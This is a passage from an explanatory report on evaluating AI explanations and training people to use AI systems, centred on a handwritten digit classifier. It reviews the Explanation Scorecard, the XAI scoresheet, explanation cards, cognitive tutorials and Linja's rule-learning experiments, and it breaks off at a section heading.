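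The scorecard can be used retrospectively, to rate explanations that already exist. At least two people should score the explanations independently, then compare their results and discuss the differences, preferably in the same room. Hoffman and colleagues had to do this remotely over several sessions, and found that this complicated the work. Raters also need to see the explanations the software produces. Many articles on explainable AI use example explanations that the researchers wrote themselves, and some do not make clear who or what produced them. A team rating its own product faces a similar temptation to score the explanation it intends to build.

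Mueller and colleagues report that the earlier version helped developers understand the strengths and weaknesses of their approach. Developers in the DARPA program generally found the scale interesting and used it to consider what they might add. These are the impressions of the people who devised the scale, and they do not show whether any team built a better system as a result.

### How the order changed

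The 2021 version by Mueller and colleagues, the Self-Explanation Scorecard, has eight rows because it counts null as the first level. The two versions also differ in what they include and how they rank it.

| Position | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1. Null | Null (unnumbered) |
| | 2. Features | 1. Surface features |
| | 3. Successes | 2. Instances of success |
| | 4. Mechanisms | 3. Instances of failure |
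| | 5. AI reasoning | 4. AI reasoning |
| | 6. Failures | 5. Diagnosis of failures |
| | 7. Comparisons | 6. Exploration |
| Highest | 8. Diagnoses of failures | 7. Interactive adaptation |

"Mechanisms" meant a general description of how the system works, such as a page explaining that the classifier learned from thousands of scanned digits. It no longer has its own level. Hoffman and colleagues now think any well-designed study would include such a description in its initial instructions, although none of the reports they examined reproduced the instructions in full. Counterfactuals moved from "Comparisons" to exploration, and the chance to manipulate the system and provoke failures moved there from diagnosis. User feedback on whether an explanation was correct appeared under failures in 2021 and now helps define the top level.

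The most important change is that the 2023 scale ranks reasoning above failures, reversing the 2021 order, so a digit classifier that comes only with its decision rule now ranks higher than one that comes only with examples of its mistakes. This reversal matters because an ordinal scale conveys only order.

Either order is defensible. Mistakes show the clerk directly where not to follow the classifier, while a rule does so only if the clerk can work out where the rule goes wrong. But a rule applies to digits that no example covers, and a diagnosis can explain failures as violations of a rule only if the rule comes first. The theory of self-explanation supports both arguments, so it can't settle which order is right. The revisions came from discussions with developers and from the raters' attempts to agree on scores, not from an experiment with users. Those discussions and attempts can make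 definitions clearer, but they can't show that one kind of explanation leads to deeper understanding than another.

The revised scale also seems to mix two ways of ranking. Levels 1 to 5 mostly concern the content of an explanation, which a person could write entirely on paper. Hoffman and colleagues describe Levels 6 and 7 as jumps in what the machine can do. Interactive software may well help people understand a system, but a clerk with a clear diagnosis on paper could understand the classifier better than one who has spent an hour erasing parts of digits at random.

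*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) sets out a scale that explicitly measures machine capability, with six levels modelled on those used for autonomous systems. A system reaches Level 2 if it recognises behavior that needs explaining and explains it without being asked. A digit classifier that detected an odd-looking six and produced a heat map unprompted would qualify, but the heat map would still be at Level 1 on the Explanation Scorecard.

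Mueller and colleagues supposed that higher-level systems generally provide more relevant information for self-explanation, but wrote that the order of the levels was not a claim about which would be most effective in a specific case. The same caution applies to the 2023 version.

### The trial on 34 systems

To try out the Scorecard, Hoffman and colleagues searched for articles on explainable AI and found 165. Three of the researchers read the abstracts and skimmed the articles. They removed reviews, opinion pieces, and articles that were about formal interpretability or had no software-generated explanations. This left 33 articles describing 34 systems, with applications ranging from film recommendations to hospital readmissions.

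Two evaluators, a cognitive psychologist specialising in education and a doctoral student in intelligent systems and robotics, scored the systems with the first version of the scale and agreed on only about half. Often they could not tell what counted as a success. For example, a film recommender displayed the proportion of people who had rated a film highly. The evaluators decided that they could not call this a success on the system's part because it described the data. After discussion, agreement rose to 70%.

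A third evaluator, also a cognitive psychologist, then scored the systems. After comparing the three sets of scores, the group dropped the assumption that a system at one level must include all the lower levels, which resolved most of the remaining disagreements. They also rewrote the definitions of Levels 4 to 7, and each evaluator changed one to three scores. Pairs of evaluators now agreed on 70% to 87% of the systems. After a final discussion, all three agreed on every system.

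The evaluators reached the last figure after talking until they agreed and changing the definitions to fit the systems they were scoring, so it does not show that the scale is reliable. The first figure is closer to the agreement two people would reach working independently, and it is low. If both evaluators had used each level as often as it appears in the final scores, they would have agreed on about 24% of the systems by chance. By that rough standard, 50% agreement is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The revised definitions may well work better, but testing this would require new raters to apply them to new systems and report their agreement before discussing anything. Knowing how far apart the raters' scores were would also help, since scores of 1 and 6 are a more serious disagreement than scores of 1 and 2.

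Adding up the scores given for the individual systems produces these totals:

| Level | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | 9 | A fraud detector that lists features of a transaction, with icons for risky and legitimate ones |
| 2. Instances of success | 3 | A traffic monitor that marks the cars contributing to its verdict of "congested" |
| 3. Instances of failure | 2 | An image classifier that shows one map for "bird" and another for "person", with the likelihood of each |
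| 4. AI reasoning | 6 | A loan system that lists the conditions a good application must meet |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | 0 | |
| 6. Exploration | 12 | A loan system that tells applicants what income would have been enough |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | 2 | A tool that lets experts refine a neural network for reading handwriting |

These totals do not match the article's conclusion, which counts 11 reports at Levels 6 and 7. The individual scores put 14 systems, from 13 reports, at those levels. The article also dates five of the high-scoring reports to 2020 or later, but the list contains six. Another summary figure, four systems at Level 1 and five at Level 6, is correct for classification systems and for decision-making systems separately, but is easy to misread as a total for both.

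The higher count is only weak evidence for the article's suggestion that the field is making progress. Going by the dates in the article, 6 of the 12 systems from 2020 or later reached Level 6 or 7, compared with 8 of the 22 earlier ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. Some of the dates are also wrong or puzzling. The search was supposed to cover 2019 to 2021, yet 15 of the systems are dated outside that period, including one from "2012" that its authors posted online in 2021. The start of the DARPA program, when five of its eleven teams' systems offered only surface features, provides a firmer comparison, but it still compares funded prototypes with a selection of published articles.

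Several individual scores are also open to question. Two image-retrieval systems have almost identical descriptions but scored 6 and 7. Both display heat maps for pictures of things like cats, tables and carrots, and let users mark which pictures belong to a class. The article cites a 2020 paper by Vilone and Longo as the source for the second system, and elsewhere cites the same paper for its list of 36 dimensions of explainability. The two entries may therefore describe a single system.

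The boundary of Level 7 is also unclear. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this level with a self-driving car that takes advice from people and a proposed trademark system whose users could highlight parts of a logo, but in the trial the car scored 4 and the trademark work scored 2. They denied the car a 7 because the advice changed its driving and not its explanations, although their definition accepts feedback that improves either. The scores for counterfactuals were inconsistent too. A system that stated the conditions under which it would have predicted shock in a patient scored 4, while systems that gave similar statements to loan applicants and others scored 6.

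Disputes over a few scores are normal in qualitative work, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that their levels leave room for interpretation. But these inconsistencies remained after three rounds of scoring by people who knew the scale very well, so a developer using it for the first time should not give much weight to a difference of one level.

### Do higher levels help users?

Hoffman and colleagues leave open whether the levels correspond to users' satisfaction and their ratings of explanation quality, whether the levels affect trust, and whether higher levels lead to richer mental models. They suggest that researchers vary the level in an experiment, but no later study seems to have done so. Such an experiment should also measure how much users rely on the system.

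Existing experiments offer indirect evidence about the Scorecard's order, and some of it is unfavourable. In Wang and Yin's comparison, reliance improved when participants saw the features behind an output, which rank at the bottom of the Scorecard, but not when they saw counterfactuals, which rank near the top. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment fits the order better, because example photographs exposed more of the AI's errors than ingredient lists did. Neither team set out to test the Scorecard, and the wording or design of an explanation may have mattered more than its type.

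The value of counterfactuals is also in dispute. Hoffman and colleagues respond to White and Garcez's argument that counterfactuals lack explanatory value by saying that it treats an explanation as finished once the user has received and understood it. In their view, a counterfactual prompts the user to explore further, and it is most useful near the boundary between two classifications, where a small change can alter the result. This explains well how counterfactuals could help the clerk, who needs to know exactly when a tail turns a 0 into a 6. But the clerk would need the time and curiosity to explore, and Hoffman and colleagues concede that some users simply take an AI system's outputs as given.

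A more basic problem is that the score doesn't depend on who the explanation is for. Hoffman and colleagues designed the levels to apply equally to explanations for developers, managers or the public. One of the two systems at Level 7 works with the same MNIST digits as Kenny and Keane's. It displays diagrams of a neural network, with coloured arrays for the activity of its neurons, and lets experts reconfigure the network. A machine-learning engineer might learn a great deal from it, but the clerk would probably get more from ten misread zeros on a sheet of paper, even though that explanation would score only 3.

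The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. One system at Level 4, called AI reasoning, gives a reason in plain English for each move a software agent makes in the video game Frogger. People in the study rated the reasons for qualities such as adequacy and resemblance to human speech. Hoffman and colleagues scored the system at Level 4 even though they note that the reasons did not describe how the agent worked. A digit classifier that gave a plausible but made-up rule would receive the same score as one that gave the rule it used.

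A direct test could use the digit classifier. Researchers would randomly assign each clerk to one of four aids: heat maps, examples of misread zeros, a diagnosis, or a screen for changing digits. Every group would study for the same length of time, because higher scorecard levels often come with more material. The clerks would then use the classifier on new forms, and the researchers would count how many of its right and wrong readings the clerks followed.

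A comparison group should also receive something that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. In the puzzle experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), some people received no explanations, some received these "placebic" explanations and some received explanations they could act on. Each attempt earned a score of 1 divided by the square root of moves × seconds, so solving a puzzle faster or in fewer moves earned a higher score.

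The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at the test puzzles, in similar proportions from each group, because they were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. They treated the rest as genuine. In a test of the Scorecard, it would be safer to analyse all the attempts as well, since people who give up or make many mistakes may be the ones the explanation didn't help.

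### Two later instruments

Two more recent proposals cover things the Scorecard leaves out. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) present a form for assessing a whole system, and they object that the Scorecard reduces each system to a single number. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose a card that accompanies an explanation and states what its reader may conclude from it.

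| | Explanation Scorecard | XAI scoresheet | Explanation card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All the explanations a system offers | A system, including access to its code and developers | The output of one explanation method, usually for one case |
| What it records | The highest of seven levels | Ticks and short answers, with no total | The explanation, where it holds and how to read it |
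| Who fills it in | Developers or independent raters | Developers, buyers or certifiers | The provider of the explanation |
| Who uses the result | Mainly developers | People choosing, specifying or approving a system | The person who receives the explanation |
| Application so far | 34 published systems | Six systems | Two worked examples, for loans and heart disease |

The scoresheet's most valuable addition is a section on veracity, whether explanations reflect the system's actual reasons. The assessor rates veracity low or high and notes what the developers have done to make the explanations reliable. An explanation taken from a log of the system's decisions is usually more reliable than one from a separate model that imitates the system. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest looking for two cases with different outputs where the explanation mentions only features that both cases share.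 For example, if the explanation for classifying a digit as a 6 is its closed loop, but the digit classifier reads another digit with the same loop as a 0, the loop can't be the whole reason.

Other sections cover general information and particular outputs. For general information, the assessor records whether users can find out how the system works, how well it works, what its risks and limitations are, and where its training data came from. For explanations of particular outputs, the form lists the kinds of question a user can ask, such as "why?", "why not?", "what if?" and "what would have to change to get a different result?" The assessor also records whether explanations indicate the system's confidence, how far they apply to similar cases, and whether the software generates them or a person has to put them together.

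The right way to fill in the form depends on who needs the explanations, so Winikoff and colleagues tell assessors to begin by identifying the users and others affected, their goals and the risks. An elderly person with a robot helper at home needs to know less about the robot's limitations than the agency that certifies it. For the digit classifier, the clerk and the manager who decides whether to buy it would have different requirements, so a single "yes" under "how well does it work?" might not suit both.

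The six trial assessments show why a single level can mislead. ChatGPT, which recommended activities for travellers, could answer many types of question about its advice, but there was no evidence that its answers reflected the real reasons for it. A planning program for a service robot kept a reliable log of what it had done and why, but its developers had to construct each explanation by hand. A system that generated medical images came with general information about how it worked and gave a confidence level for an individual image, but could not explain it.

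The scoresheet takes more effort than the Scorecard, and its results are harder to compare at a glance. It has also had no independent test. Only Winikoff and colleagues had used it when they published it, and they did not report how often separate assessors would give the same answers. Their examples show that the scoresheet can describe very different systems, but not that using it leads anyone to choose a better system.

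Explanation cards address a later stage, when someone has an explanation and must decide how to use it. A bank might tell an applicant with $4,000 in her account that she would have received a loan if she had had $14,000. She would assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that $14,000 would still be enough when she was two years older. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be false, and she can't tell from the counterfactual explanation alone.

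Günther and colleagues make these assumptions precise. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant with characteristics x, and let t be the score needed for a loan. The applicant starts at x₀, and the counterfactual suggests she move to x_C.

- The counterfactual is stable if there is a range of values around x_C throughout which f(x) ≥ t. Small changes in her age or income then do not cost her the loan.
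- It is stable around the input if, throughout a range of values around x₀, f(x) < t but f(x + x_C − x₀) ≥ t. Similar applicants are then refused a loan and would get one by making the same change.

They prove that a counterfactual is informative, in a technical sense, about how the model behaves if and only if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. This is a minimal standard, because the range could still be too narrow to be useful, so the bank must state how wide it is.

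The advice on the sample card, which is based on German credit data, is to save 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger sum also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. A change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision, but a change in housing would not. The bank's original sentence would score 6 on the Explanation Scorecard with or without these details, but an applicant who followed it without them could waste years.

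The second card covers SHAP for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. SHAP is a popular method that splits a prediction into the model's average prediction plus a contribution from each feature. For one 43-year-old patient, age contributes −0.22. The doctor may look at a plot of many patients, see that the contribution of age rises between ages 43 and 53, and conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. For some patients, the model would predict a lower risk, because changing a patient's age can also change the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. The plot for age doesn't show these changes.

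To check, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each while keeping everything else fixed, and draws lines marking the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age on the prediction only if the lines are close together. A card can therefore show the doctor when not to rely on an explanation, which none of the Scorecard's levels does.

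Under this arrangement, the provider has to find out what an explanation means before handing it over. Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help companies meet the EU AI Act's requirement that users be able to interpret the outputs of high-risk systems. That requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others. No regulator has yet endorsed this legal argument. Each explanation method and setting would also need its own card. The existing designs are for tables of data, so the clerk's scanned digits would need a different design.

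Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. The loan card is in plain language, so an applicant could probably use it without help. The doctor's card has a plot for every feature, each with its own pair of lines, so a busy doctor may look only at whether the curve goes up.

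## Writing a cognitive tutorial

In 2011 Shane Mueller and Gary Klein proposed an Experiential User Guide to give people better mental models of intelligent software tools. The guide takes the user through cases that show how the tool behaves, including some where it stops being reliable, whereas an ordinary manual explains what each function does. A guide to the digit classifier might have the clerk compare a zero that the classifier reads correctly with a similar one that it misreads.

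Cognitive tutorials have the same purpose. Mueller, Klein and three colleagues wrote a guide to writing them in 2021. Linja based a training method on that guide in *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), a doctoral dissertation that Mueller supervised.

Cognitive tutorials are easy to confuse with cognitive tutors, an older kind of teaching software. A cognitive tutor is always a program with a model of its learner, whereas a cognitive tutorial can be a sheet of paper. TEL Thesaurus' *Cognitive tutor*, a reference entry on learning technology, traces the older term to a project at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1980s. John Anderson and his colleagues based each tutor on a cognitive model of the skill being taught, which the program used to work out where the student was in a task. Ritter, in *Authoring Model-Tracing Tutors*, describes the commercial products that followed, for high-school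 algebra and geometry. Researchers also used the approach to teach flight crews cockpit automation, so cognitive tutors, too, can teach people about automatic systems.

Cognitive tutors typically take 200 to 300 hours of developer time to build for each hour of instruction, according to *Designing Teachable Systems for Intelligent Tutor Authoring* (Gupta and MacLellan, 2021). Linja calls Explicit Rule Learning low-cost and reports preparing a tutorial on a self-driving system in under six weeks, without access to the car or its code. But six weeks of full-time work is about 240 hours, and learners spent only 45 minutes on the whole session, including questionnaires and a test, so the method may save less time than it seems to. The clearer advantage is that someone with no programming skills or inside knowledge can write the material.

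### Finding out what to teach

The writer should start with what users get wrong. Google PAIR's *Mental models*, a worksheet for designers of AI products, asks what steps experts in each user group follow now, how much those steps vary, and what mental models users may already have as a result. In its example, some people scan their inbox for important mail and others set up filters, so the two groups may expect different things from software that sorts their mail.

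For the digit classifier, the writer could ask several clerks which digits they check and why, then show them ten scanned digits and have them predict how the classifier will read each one. One clerk might think only digits labeled 0 need checking, and another might think thick pens cause the errors. A list of the classifier's errors would not reveal these beliefs, and a tutorial that didn't address them might not change them.

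Next, the writer collects the system's regular successes and failures. Linja suggests interviewing expert users and developers, watching people work, reading user forums and bug databases, and trying the system by hand. This should produce a list of problems, and stories and cases to use later as examples. Linja advises against choosing the lessons at this stage, since doing so could stop the writer from noticing other problems.

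Reports of failures also need comparison with successes. People rarely write to a forum about digits that the classifier read correctly, so complaints show that an error happens but not how often. For the digits, Linja used the Discovery Platform, which Mueller and colleagues include among their non-algorithms, and sorted its examples by eye. Each pair of commonly confused digits yielded two to five patterns. For instance, fours with closed tops often came out as nines. Linja then counted how the classifier had read 100 fours with closed tops and 100 with open ones. This comparison was needed because a closed top wouldn't help the clerk predict errors if the classifier misread both kinds equally often.

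The writer then sets learning objectives that are specific enough to test, such as "can predict which zeros the classifier will read as sixes" rather than "understands the classifier". "Can pick out the sixes that need checking" is also testable and is closer to the job. Linja recommends considering who the learners are, how they will use the system, what other training they have, and how serious each kind of error is. Experienced users may need lessons on rare anomalies instead of the basics. Linja also expects they could skip the practice, but the experiments included only novices.

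### Choosing a format

Linja lists about ten formats for cognitive tutorials without comparing them. The uses in the right-hand column are therefore suggestions.

| Format | What the learner does | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Follows a case from input to output | People who have never seen the system work |
| Forced-choice scenario | Picks one of a few predictions or actions | Decisions with clear options, such as accepting a 6 or checking it |
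| Induced errors and troubleshooting | Makes the system fail, or works out why it did | Failures that are safe to reproduce, such as a misread digit but not a car crash |
| Contrasting cases | Compares two similar inputs with different outputs | Sharp boundaries |
| Semifactual-counterfactual sequence | Follows a series of changes until the output switches | Gradual boundaries, such as how wide a gap in a zero has to be |
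| Rule training or untraining | Learns a regularity, or unlearns a false one | Systematic errors, and mistaken beliefs about them |
| Expert comparison, including the ShadowBox method | Tackles a new case, then sees how experts handled it | Judgements that are hard to reduce to a rule |
| Mental model matrix | Studies a grid of how the system works and fails, and how people adapt to it or get confused | An overview of a complicated system |
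| Cheat sheet | Looks up short reminders | Refreshing the memory at work after training |

A tutorial can combine several of these methods. The clerk might study a rule illustrated by contrasting cases, practise with forced-choice questions and keep a cheat sheet by the screen. The cheat sheet would be a poor substitute for the rest because it gives no practice in recognising the digits.

### Why teach rules as well as examples

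Linja argues that examples alone leave too much work to the learner. The simplest tutorial for the clerk would be a page of misread zeros, which might have gaps in their loops but might also be slanted, narrow or faint. The clerk would have to work out which features mattered and how much. People also tend to judge by overall resemblance, so they may mistake a whale for a fish. And when a learner who has seen only examples makes a wrong prediction, it is hard to tell which of the many inferences behind it was mistaken.

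A stated rule directs the learner's attention to the relevant feature, is easier to remember than dozens of separate cases, and applies to digits the tutorial doesn't show. Learners still need the examples because the wording of a rule is often vague. For instance, a clerk won't know exactly what "a zero with an open loop" covers until they have seen how small a gap can cause an error.

Rules have disadvantages too. Linja acknowledges that analogies with earlier cases can be more flexible than rules with fixed conditions, and that novices may apply a rule too rigidly. If the writer chooses the wrong rule, everyone who takes the tutorial learns the same mistake. Even so, in Linja's experiments, people learned to predict a system's output better from rules with practice than from examples alone.

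### Choosing the rules

Explicit Rule Learning, the kind of cognitive tutorial Linja developed, teaches each rule with a one-page card and then has learners practise applying it. Rules get priority if they describe something likely to happen or an error with serious consequences. Each rule should also reveal something general about how the system works, and no two should cover the same case. For the digits, Linja began with about twenty patterns and kept the two most reliable for each of four pairs, making eight rules.

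Linja judged how likely an error was by how often the classifier made it when a digit had the relevant feature. A tutorial writer should also consider how often that feature appears. If the classifier nearly always misreads a shape that appears once in ten thousand forms, and half the time misreads another that appears every day, the clerk needs the rule about the second shape more.

Sometimes the writer can't measure either frequency. One of Linja's rules concerned Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that drives under human supervision. Drivers reported on social media that the car tended to travel down the middle of residential roads without painted lanes. Measuring how often this happened would have required testing the car on many roads, so the card showed a yellow traffic light instead of a percentage. But the traffic lights represented danger as well as likelihood, with green for the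 least of both and red for the most, so no colour suits an error that is rare but deadly. It would be better to show likelihood and severity separately, and to say that both are estimates.

### A rule card for zeros read as sixes

Linja's cards have four main parts: an explanation of the rule, pictures of cases that follow it and cases that don't, a probability, and a summary of how well the rule works. The explanation should also cover the likely reason for the system's behavior, the context in which the rule applies, and the boundary at which the output changes.

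The card below uses one of Linja's rules for zeros read as sixes. This rule concerns gaps in the loop rather than tails. The reason and the first two counts are Linja's, but the third count and the digits described are invented. The last two rows adapt the card to the clerk's job.

| Part of the card | Text or pictures |
|---|---|
| Rule | If a zero's loop is not closed, the classifier will probably read it as a 6. |
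| Context | This rule is for single handwritten zeros. It does not cover sixes read as zeros. |
| Possible reason | An open loop looks more like the sixes the classifier learned from than like the zeros. |
| Cases that follow the rule | Four zeros with gaps, in different handwriting, all read as 6. |
| Exceptions | One zero with a gap, read correctly as 0. One closed zero, read as 6. |
| Boundary | Two nearly identical zeros. In one the ends of the stroke touch, and the classifier reads 0. In the other they just miss, and it reads 6. |
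| Probability | Out of 100 zeros with open loops, the classifier read 78 as 6. Out of 100 with closed loops, it read 60 as 0. |
| Summary | A gap makes this error likely but not certain. Closing the loop does not rule it out. |
| When the screen shows a 6 | Out of 100 open-topped digits that the classifier read as 6, 30 were really zeros (illustrative figure). Two genuine sixes appear here for comparison. |
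| What to do | If a 6 has an open top, look at the form. Change it only if the writer meant a zero. |

The last two rows are there because the clerk starts with a 6 on the screen and has to decide whether it is correct. In the later digit experiments, Linja's material for this pair contained zeros read as 0 and zeros read as 6, but no genuine sixes. That is enough to teach people to predict how the classifier will read a zero, but a clerk trained only on such material might change genuine sixes to zeros.

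The 78% figure may also mislead. Linja reports that the classifier correctly identified 89.2% of test digits, but only 5,000 of the 10,000 cases it was trained on. If the 200 zeros came from a collection with this many errors, the card overstates how often the classifier would misread such zeros on ordinary forms. Anyone writing a card for real clerks should count cases in a random sample of the clerks' own forms.

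The onboarding card in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) lists the system's average accuracy alongside its accuracy for particular kinds of input, such as images with more than five traffic lights. Adding average accuracy to the clerk's card would show that most digits need no special attention.

### Practice, feedback and testing

After reading a card, learners practise on realistic cases. In the driving tutorial, Linja gave them two practice questions after each of two cards, then four mixed questions in which they had to decide which rule applied. The mixed questions are closer to real work, where people aren't told in advance which rule is relevant.

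Feedback follows each answer immediately. If the learner is right, it confirms this and repeats how the rule applies to the case. If the learner is wrong, it names the rule that should have been used and explains why. A practice item for the zero card could look like this:

- **Case:** A handwritten zero starts at the top, curves round to the left and stops just short of where it began, leaving a small gap.
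- **Question:** Will the classifier read this as 0 or 6?
- **Feedback for "6":** Correct. The loop is open, and the classifier usually reads zeros with open loops as 6.
- **Feedback for "0":** Incorrect. You can see that this is a zero, but the question is how the classifier will read it. The open-loop rule applies because the ends of the stroke do not meet, so 6 is more likely.

The practice should include some exceptions to the rule, or learners might treat 78% as 100%. But a learner who applies the rule correctly to an exception will give the wrong answer, and the usual feedback would be misleading and might make them abandon a useful rule after one failure. The feedback for exceptions should be something like: "Under the rule, 6 was the better guess, but this was one of the zeros with a gap that the classifier reads correctly."

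The clerk should also practise deciding whether to accept the classifier's answer. Another item could show scanned digits that the classifier read as 6, some of them correctly, and ask the clerk to accept or change each reading.

Linja treats a final test as optional but useful for checking both the learners and the rules. In the test, people predict the system's output for new cases, with or without a confidence rating. For the clerk, the test should also measure reliance on the system. Some test digits should fit none of the tutorial's rules, since the tutorial will not cover every shape on the forms.

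### How a tutorial can go wrong

Rules can overlap. Suppose a second card says that the classifier usually reads very round zeros correctly. A very round zero with a gap now fits both cards, which give different predictions. Linja found digits like this in the material for one experiment and removed them before the next, which made the rules easier to learn and test. A clerk can't remove them from the forms, so the writer should tally the classifier's outputs for round zeros with gaps, then state on the cards which rule takes priority or write a separate rule for the combination.

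A rule may also rest on too few cases. If the classifier misreads eight out of ten zeros with gaps, the true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. With 78 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 69% to 85%. (These are 95% confidence intervals, assuming a random sample.) Counting more cases won't help much if the writer tests a pattern on the same digits that suggested it, because some patterns will fit any one batch by chance. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022), which uses software to find rules that describe a model's errors, sets aside a tenth of the data and discards any rule that is less than 60% accurate on it. A person can do the same by looking for patterns in one box of forms and testing them on another.

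Some of Linja's own sample rules for well-known products need this kind of check. According to one, Google Translate ignores context and idioms, so "She caught a cold" might come out as "She captured a cold". The rule comes with no count of successes and failures. It is a reasonable hypothesis to test, but a translator who learned it as fact might waste time checking idioms that the software handles well.

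Even when the rule is true, the examples can suggest a false one. If all the misread zeros on the card are in thick pen and all the correctly read ones are in thin pen, the clerk may learn to look for thick pens. The two groups should have a similar mix of handwriting and differ consistently only in the gap. Wording can also mislead. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) examines how such biases can distort people's interpretation of even a single rule. The writer should therefore check what learners took from the card.

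One way to check what users have learned is to ask them to write the lesson down. Participants in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) did this while learning about a simulated AI system. Because the researchers had built the AI's pattern of errors, they could compare each written lesson with the correct one.

The most serious mistake is to aim for more trust, because a good tutorial may rightly lower it. Linja's goals for Explicit Rule Learning include higher trust as well as more accurate mental models. When trust scores fell in the driving experiment, Linja suggested that showing people more of the system's successes might restore them. That could help a clerk who has started retyping every 6 by hand, but it would harm a clerk who already accepts everything on the screen, by reinforcing the habit the tutorial was supposed to change. The balance of successes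 and failures in a tutorial should depend on which mistake its users are making.

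## Experiments on rule-based tutorials

Linja developed and tested Explicit Rule Learning in five studies, each with 45 to 58 undergraduates at Michigan Technological University. The students took part online for course credit and had no experience with the systems they learned about. They predicted how a classifier would label handwritten digits in the first four studies and what a Tesla would do while driving itself in the fifth.

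In each digit study, Linja used four pairs of digits that the classifier tends to confuse: 0 and 6, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, and 4 and 9. Each student received a different kind of training for each pair. For instance, a student might learn about zeros from a rule card and about fours from examples. The student then predicted how the classifier would read 32 test digits per pair, 128 in all. Linja rotated the pairs and kinds of training across four versions of each study, so that no kind of training always came first or always went with the easiest pair. Comparing each student's results across kinds of training largely cancels out differences in ability, so a small sample gives more information.

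The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which sorts cases by drawing boundaries between classes and is simpler than a neural network. It reads most digits correctly, but Linja chose digits for the studies so that it misread about half of them, and told the students this. A student who always predicted a correct reading would therefore have scored about 50%.

The table shows the proportion of correct predictions after each kind of training. A dash means the study did not include that kind of training.

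| Training | Study 1 (58 students) | Study 2 (51) | Study 3 (45) | Study 4 (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Examples of correct readings | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Examples of misreadings | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Both kinds of example, interleaved | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.81 | – |
| Both kinds of example, in blocks | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | – | 0.85 |
| Practice with feedback only | – | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
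| Rule card and practice | – | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

### Learning from examples alone

In Study 1 the students saw 40 examples for each pair and had to work out on their own how the classifier behaved. They learned very little. They scored 51% after seeing only correct readings and 55% or 56% after seeing sets that included misreadings. This difference was statistically significant, but the order of the examples had no significant effect. The result fits the Explanation Scorecard's ranking of failures above successes, but a gap of five percentage points between two scores close to chance is weak support for that ranking.

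The scoring may have made the results look slightly worse than they were. Students could answer "I don't know", which counted as wrong, so a student who guessed but sometimes chose that answer would have scored below 50%. Linja also tried a scoring method that gave credit for confidence and found a negligible difference. From Study 2 on, students had to choose one of the two digits.

Students may also have scored low because they predicted what they would have read themselves. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, argues that people expect AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. A student who easily recognises an untidy zero may assume that the classifier will too. Linja raised this possibility but had not asked the students for their reasons. The instructions for Study 2 put more stress on predicting the classifier's answer.

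Linja also changed the digits. In Study 1, the test on 0 and 6 used randomly chosen images, both zeros that the classifier had misread as sixes and sixes it had misread as zeros. Study 2 used only zeros for that pair, which Linja selected after looking for patterns in the classifier's errors. Accuracy after interleaved examples rose from 56% in Study 1 to 69% in Study 2. But students in Study 2 who had no training scored 65%, so the examples added only four percentage points. Study 1 had no untrained condition, so it's unclear whether students learned anything from its examples.

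Examples can also make a classifier's errors seem more correct. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports this effect in two experiments, with 349 participants in total, that used software-selected examples as explanations. Linja's students saw their examples before the test instead of alongside each answer, and nobody asked them whether an error seemed reasonable. Rule cards could have the same effect, since they give a plausible reason for each error. A clerk who learns that an open zero looks like a six may find the mistake easier to excuse, even though the card was meant to help get it corrected.

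### What the card and the practice contributed

Study 2 introduced the rules. In one condition students read the rule cards and then practised with feedback, and in another they only practised. Both conditions averaged 73%, eight points above no training and four above examples, so reading the cards had no measurable benefit beyond practice. Linja likewise concluded that the cards didn't seem to matter. However, the dissertation states that every kind of training differed significantly from every other, which is hard to reconcile with two identical averages.

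However, the practice feedback also stated the rules, so students who never saw a card still learned them, one case at a time and after committing to an answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the rules themselves were useless.

In Study 3 the card did help. Students scored 87% after practice alone and 92% after the card and practice, a significant difference. Study 4 added a condition with the card alone. Students scored 85% with the card, 88% with practice and 91% with both. Scores with both were significantly higher than with the card alone, but not significantly higher than with practice alone. Across the three studies, adding a card to practice raised scores by zero, five and three points, while adding practice to a card raised them by six points in the one study that tested it. A tutorial writer with time to prepare only one should probably choose practice, as long as the feedback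 states the rule. Linja suggests that the card might be more useful later, for reference at work, but none of the studies tested this.

Linja concludes that rules teach better than examples. In Studies 2 and 3, the students who learned rules scored higher, but they also got practice and feedback, which the students who studied examples did not. A fair comparison would have let the examples group practise too, with feedback that gave only the right answer. The groups may also have spent different amounts of time on the material, because Linja required students to look at each card for at least a minute but set no minimum for the other material.

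The closest thing to a direct comparison is between Studies 3 and 4. In Study 3, Linja used the same pictures on the cards and in the set of examples, so differences between the pictures cannot explain the results. The examples raised accuracy eight points above no training. In Study 4, with the materials otherwise unchanged, the card alone raised it 11 points. The written rule, with its probability and summary, may therefore have added about three points to what students could learn from the pictures, but even this small advantage is uncertain because the two figures come from different students.

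### Test digits chosen to fit the rules

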